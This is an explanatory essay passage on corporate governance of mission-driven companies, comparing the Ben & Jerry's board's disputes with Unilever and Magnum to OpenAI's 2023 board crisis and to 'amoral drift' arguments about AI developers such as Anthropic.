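More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. Besides New York, Fried and Reiter name Florida, Texas, Illinois, Colorado and Arizona. Gioino lists New Jersey instead of Colorado and puts the total at almost $1 billion.

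Unilever was worth about $150 billion at the time, so the pension funds sold shares worth less than 1% of the company. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the announcement, but it also published disappointing results in the same days, and one of the news reports that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after both the boycott and a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK. The board clearly lost Unilever money and caused it trouble, but nobody has measured how much of the damage was due to the board.

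### How the dispute ended

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. His license had been about to expire, but as an owner he could sell the ice cream indefinitely without one, so the board could no longer use its power over licensing to stop him.

The board sued Unilever that July and won some concessions in a December 2022 settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and a later amendment set the purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. If Unilever paid in full, the two commitments would provide at least $25 million for causes the board favored.

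In November 2024 the board sued again. It accused Unilever of blocking donations, failing to pay the farmers and stopping four attempts to post about Israel. Unilever denied the claims, and an arbitrator had already found that Unilever had reasonably refused Mittal's first choice of charities.

Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. During the spinoff, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a nine-year term limit and a new code of conduct that independent directors had to sign. The term limit counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the code. That left only the two company appointees, and Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair who would choose the other directors.

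The former directors challenged the changes in court. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that claims about payments and governance survived. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Magnum, a party to the dispute, has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional".

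### Fried's criticism and the founders' defense

Fried uses "Ben & Jerry's risk" to describe the danger that people who answer to nobody may both harm investors and defeat their own mission. A company can pay managers for higher profits, but it has no comparable way to reward directors for serving an open-ended social purpose. Such directors have no boss and no measure of their performance, and Fried thinks they can do too much as easily as too little.

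He and Reiter also argue that the boycott was not part of the board's job. The mission that Unilever agreed to preserve centered on sustainability, charity and food ingredients, and the company's articles described it as "nonpartisan". Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's think a company should keep to its mission even when people disagree with it. Cohen told VTDigger that the dispute was about "the heart and soul of Ben & Jerry's" and whether it would keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In June 2026 he accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing President Trump. Magnum replied that the brand was still a "bold voice for social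 justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*). Greenfield had already quit during the dispute.

Cohen's defense explains why a company might want an independent board, but it does not address Fried's point about results. The directors wanted the ice cream out of the territories, but Zinger can now sell it there permanently. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Either way, the board had started a dispute with Unilever, which owned the assets, paid the staff and could sell the business.

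Ben & Jerry's is an imperfect comparison for AI developers because its board never had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's Trust elects directors who have that power along with a board's other ordinary powers, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more control.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members on the morning of November 17, 2023: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On a video call, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. Investors had no legal right to vote on the decision. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit business and had committed up to $13 billion, learned of it minutes before the public did.

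| Date | The board | Staff and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | Dismisses Altman and names Mira Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigns; Microsoft publicly backs the partnership and privately presses for Altman's return |
| November 19 | Stands by its decision and replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft offers Altman, Brockman and their colleagues jobs |
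| November 20 | Sutskever publicly regrets his part in the dismissal | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and Altman returns |
| November 21–22 | Reinstates Altman; all the directors except D'Angelo agree to leave | |
| November 29 | The new board takes over | Microsoft gains the right to a board observer |

Sutskever and Murati both signed the employees' letter. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

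That answer was legally defensible, but it would not have helped much. If the directors had held out, Altman could have led most of the same researchers inside Microsoft, a conventional company where no nonprofit could overrule him. The board's power to dismiss him depended on his wanting to work at OpenAI, and on the staff and Microsoft continuing without him. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

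The board also prepared badly. It told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it had not won over the staff or the largest investor beforehand. The episode shows that formal control is not enough by itself, but a board that had documented a safety problem and gained some allies might have lasted longer.

Fried counts OpenAI as a second case of the same risk, because the directors endangered investors, and then Altman returned and most of the directors left the board. His reading assumes that they acted at least partly out of concern for safety. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the firing. The motives are still in dispute, and Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety. They also blame the episode for the later departures of Murati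 and Sutskever, but Murati and Sutskever had both asked for Altman's return, so the board is only one possible cause.

### Few lawsuits over public benefit

PBCs rarely reach this kind of crisis, and courts have rarely ruled on them. Fried and Reiter quote lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, including Amy Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's Trust. The lawyers wrote in February 2022 that no case law addressed PBCs specifically, though thousands of cases guide the directors of ordinary companies. Delaware had created the form more than eight years earlier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, still found very little public litigation over how directors treat a company's purpose.

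The lack of lawsuits may have more to do with legal barriers than with companies keeping their promises, since few stockholders qualify to sue and the legal test strongly favors directors.

Exits are hard to count because a private company can give up benefit corporation status by amending its charter, and it doesn't have to announce the change. xAI's exit from Nevada's version went unreported for more than 15 months. Listed benefit corporations, which now include Anthropic as well as Warby Parker and Lemonade, are easier to follow. Their annual accounts show what they earn, but can't be used to tell whether a public purpose changed their conduct, because they don't show what the companies would have done without one.

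Much of the scholarship is therefore based on the statute. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon doubted in 2021 that the PBC form could move directors away from maximizing stockholders' returns. The Harvard chapter cites Jens Dammann, who studied publicly traded PBCs empirically, among the scholars who doubt that anyone can hold directors accountable for sacrificing the public interest.

Companies controlled by foundations have a longer and better record. Research on them, mostly from Europe, suggests that they do well commercially and can protect long-term aims. Two examples help explain part of that success. A trust that pays for a school elects the directors of the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research appoints a majority of the board at the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Both charities need their company's profits to do their work, so they seldom have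 to choose between mission and money. Fried and Reiter argue that these cases should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI's foundation may have to stop a profitable product that is dangerous. The cases are equally weak evidence that a foundation would stop such a product.

### The amoral-drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a public company sheds its social commitments. For example, a company might have a million shares worth $100 each, every one held by a different person. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits by polluting a river. Each stockholder would give up $10 to save the river if the choice were theirs alone. But one share almost never decides a takeover, so a stockholder who refuses will probably lose $10 without saving the river, and most sell. A board that expects this may start polluting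 first to keep the bidder away.

Hart and Zingales recommend taking power away from stockholders, for example with special share classes or a board like a foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. A private AI company has few scattered stockholders, but its engineers and computing suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", own or expect a share of its future profits and can cripple it by leaving. Unlike ordinary employees on fixed salaries, who prefer a stable employer, engineers with valuable stock gain from risky growth and can easily find another job.

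OpenAI in 2023 fits this account well. While the board held out, investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the stock at zero. Three months after Altman's return, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The letter's signers had a lot of money at stake. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry at a board that would not explain itself, and the chapter acknowledges that its explanation of their motives is speculative.

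Later events at OpenAI fit the chapter's account less well. When the chapter was published, the company still planned to end nonprofit control. Investors did get the profit cap removed, but the nonprofit kept its power over the board because two attorneys general, who own no stock, could object to the plan.

The other cases support parts of the argument. The Ben & Jerry's directors did not drift toward profit in 25 years, but their owner removed them, which protected profit anyway. At xAI, Musk had enough control to drop the public purpose without any push from staff or suppliers, and no such push is on record.

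Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had relaxed its safety policy. The company used to pause work on models it might class as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so when a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Competition explains that change better than pressure from employees does, so a company could drift from its mission even if no employees owned stock. Anthropic's listing also gave employees a vote in disputes over one of the Trust's board seats, which means some of the chapter's superstakeholders could settle those disputes.

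The chapter discusses two remedies. A company could tie employees' stock awards to safety goals, but such awards usually pay out after three years, while the worst harms might take decades to appear. Whoever measures safety would also control people's pay. Alternatively, the company could raise low-interest debt that converts to stock if the founders abandon the mission. It could then pay staff in cash, and the conversion would dilute the owners. But it would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept low returns for the sake of the mission.

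### What a board can do without winning

A mission structure can be useful even if it fails in the largest disputes. It can slow a decision, make a company explain itself in public, or change the result when the company has no strong preference. The Waterbury plant is a small example of the last, since Unilever could afford to keep one factory open and the board's objection apparently settled the question.

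There is evidence of the other two effects at OpenAI. Its Safety and Security Committee has twice formally asked the company to delay a model, according to the committee's chair. The nonprofit lost to its own employees in 2023 but remained a charity in law, which gave the attorneys general grounds to negotiate for about a year and publish the terms. Most of the directors who fired Altman were gone by then, but the legal obligations they had tried to enforce still constrained the board.

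Public fights are also a biased sample. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever resolved conflicts privately for two decades, and outsiders learned about Waterbury only because the board described it in a lawsuit. If most of the boards' wins stay private while their losses become public, boards will seem less effective than they are. Fried himself expects Anthropic's trustees to move the company in their direction, as long as they do not push investors too far.

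Nobody can count these quiet successes, though, and the people who report them usually have a motive for doing so. Fried and Reiter add that one cautious company may achieve little if its rivals take up the projects it abandons, or if its engineers leave and build them elsewhere. A committee that delays a flawed model for three months protects users from that model, but not from an equally dangerous one that a rival releases in the meantime.
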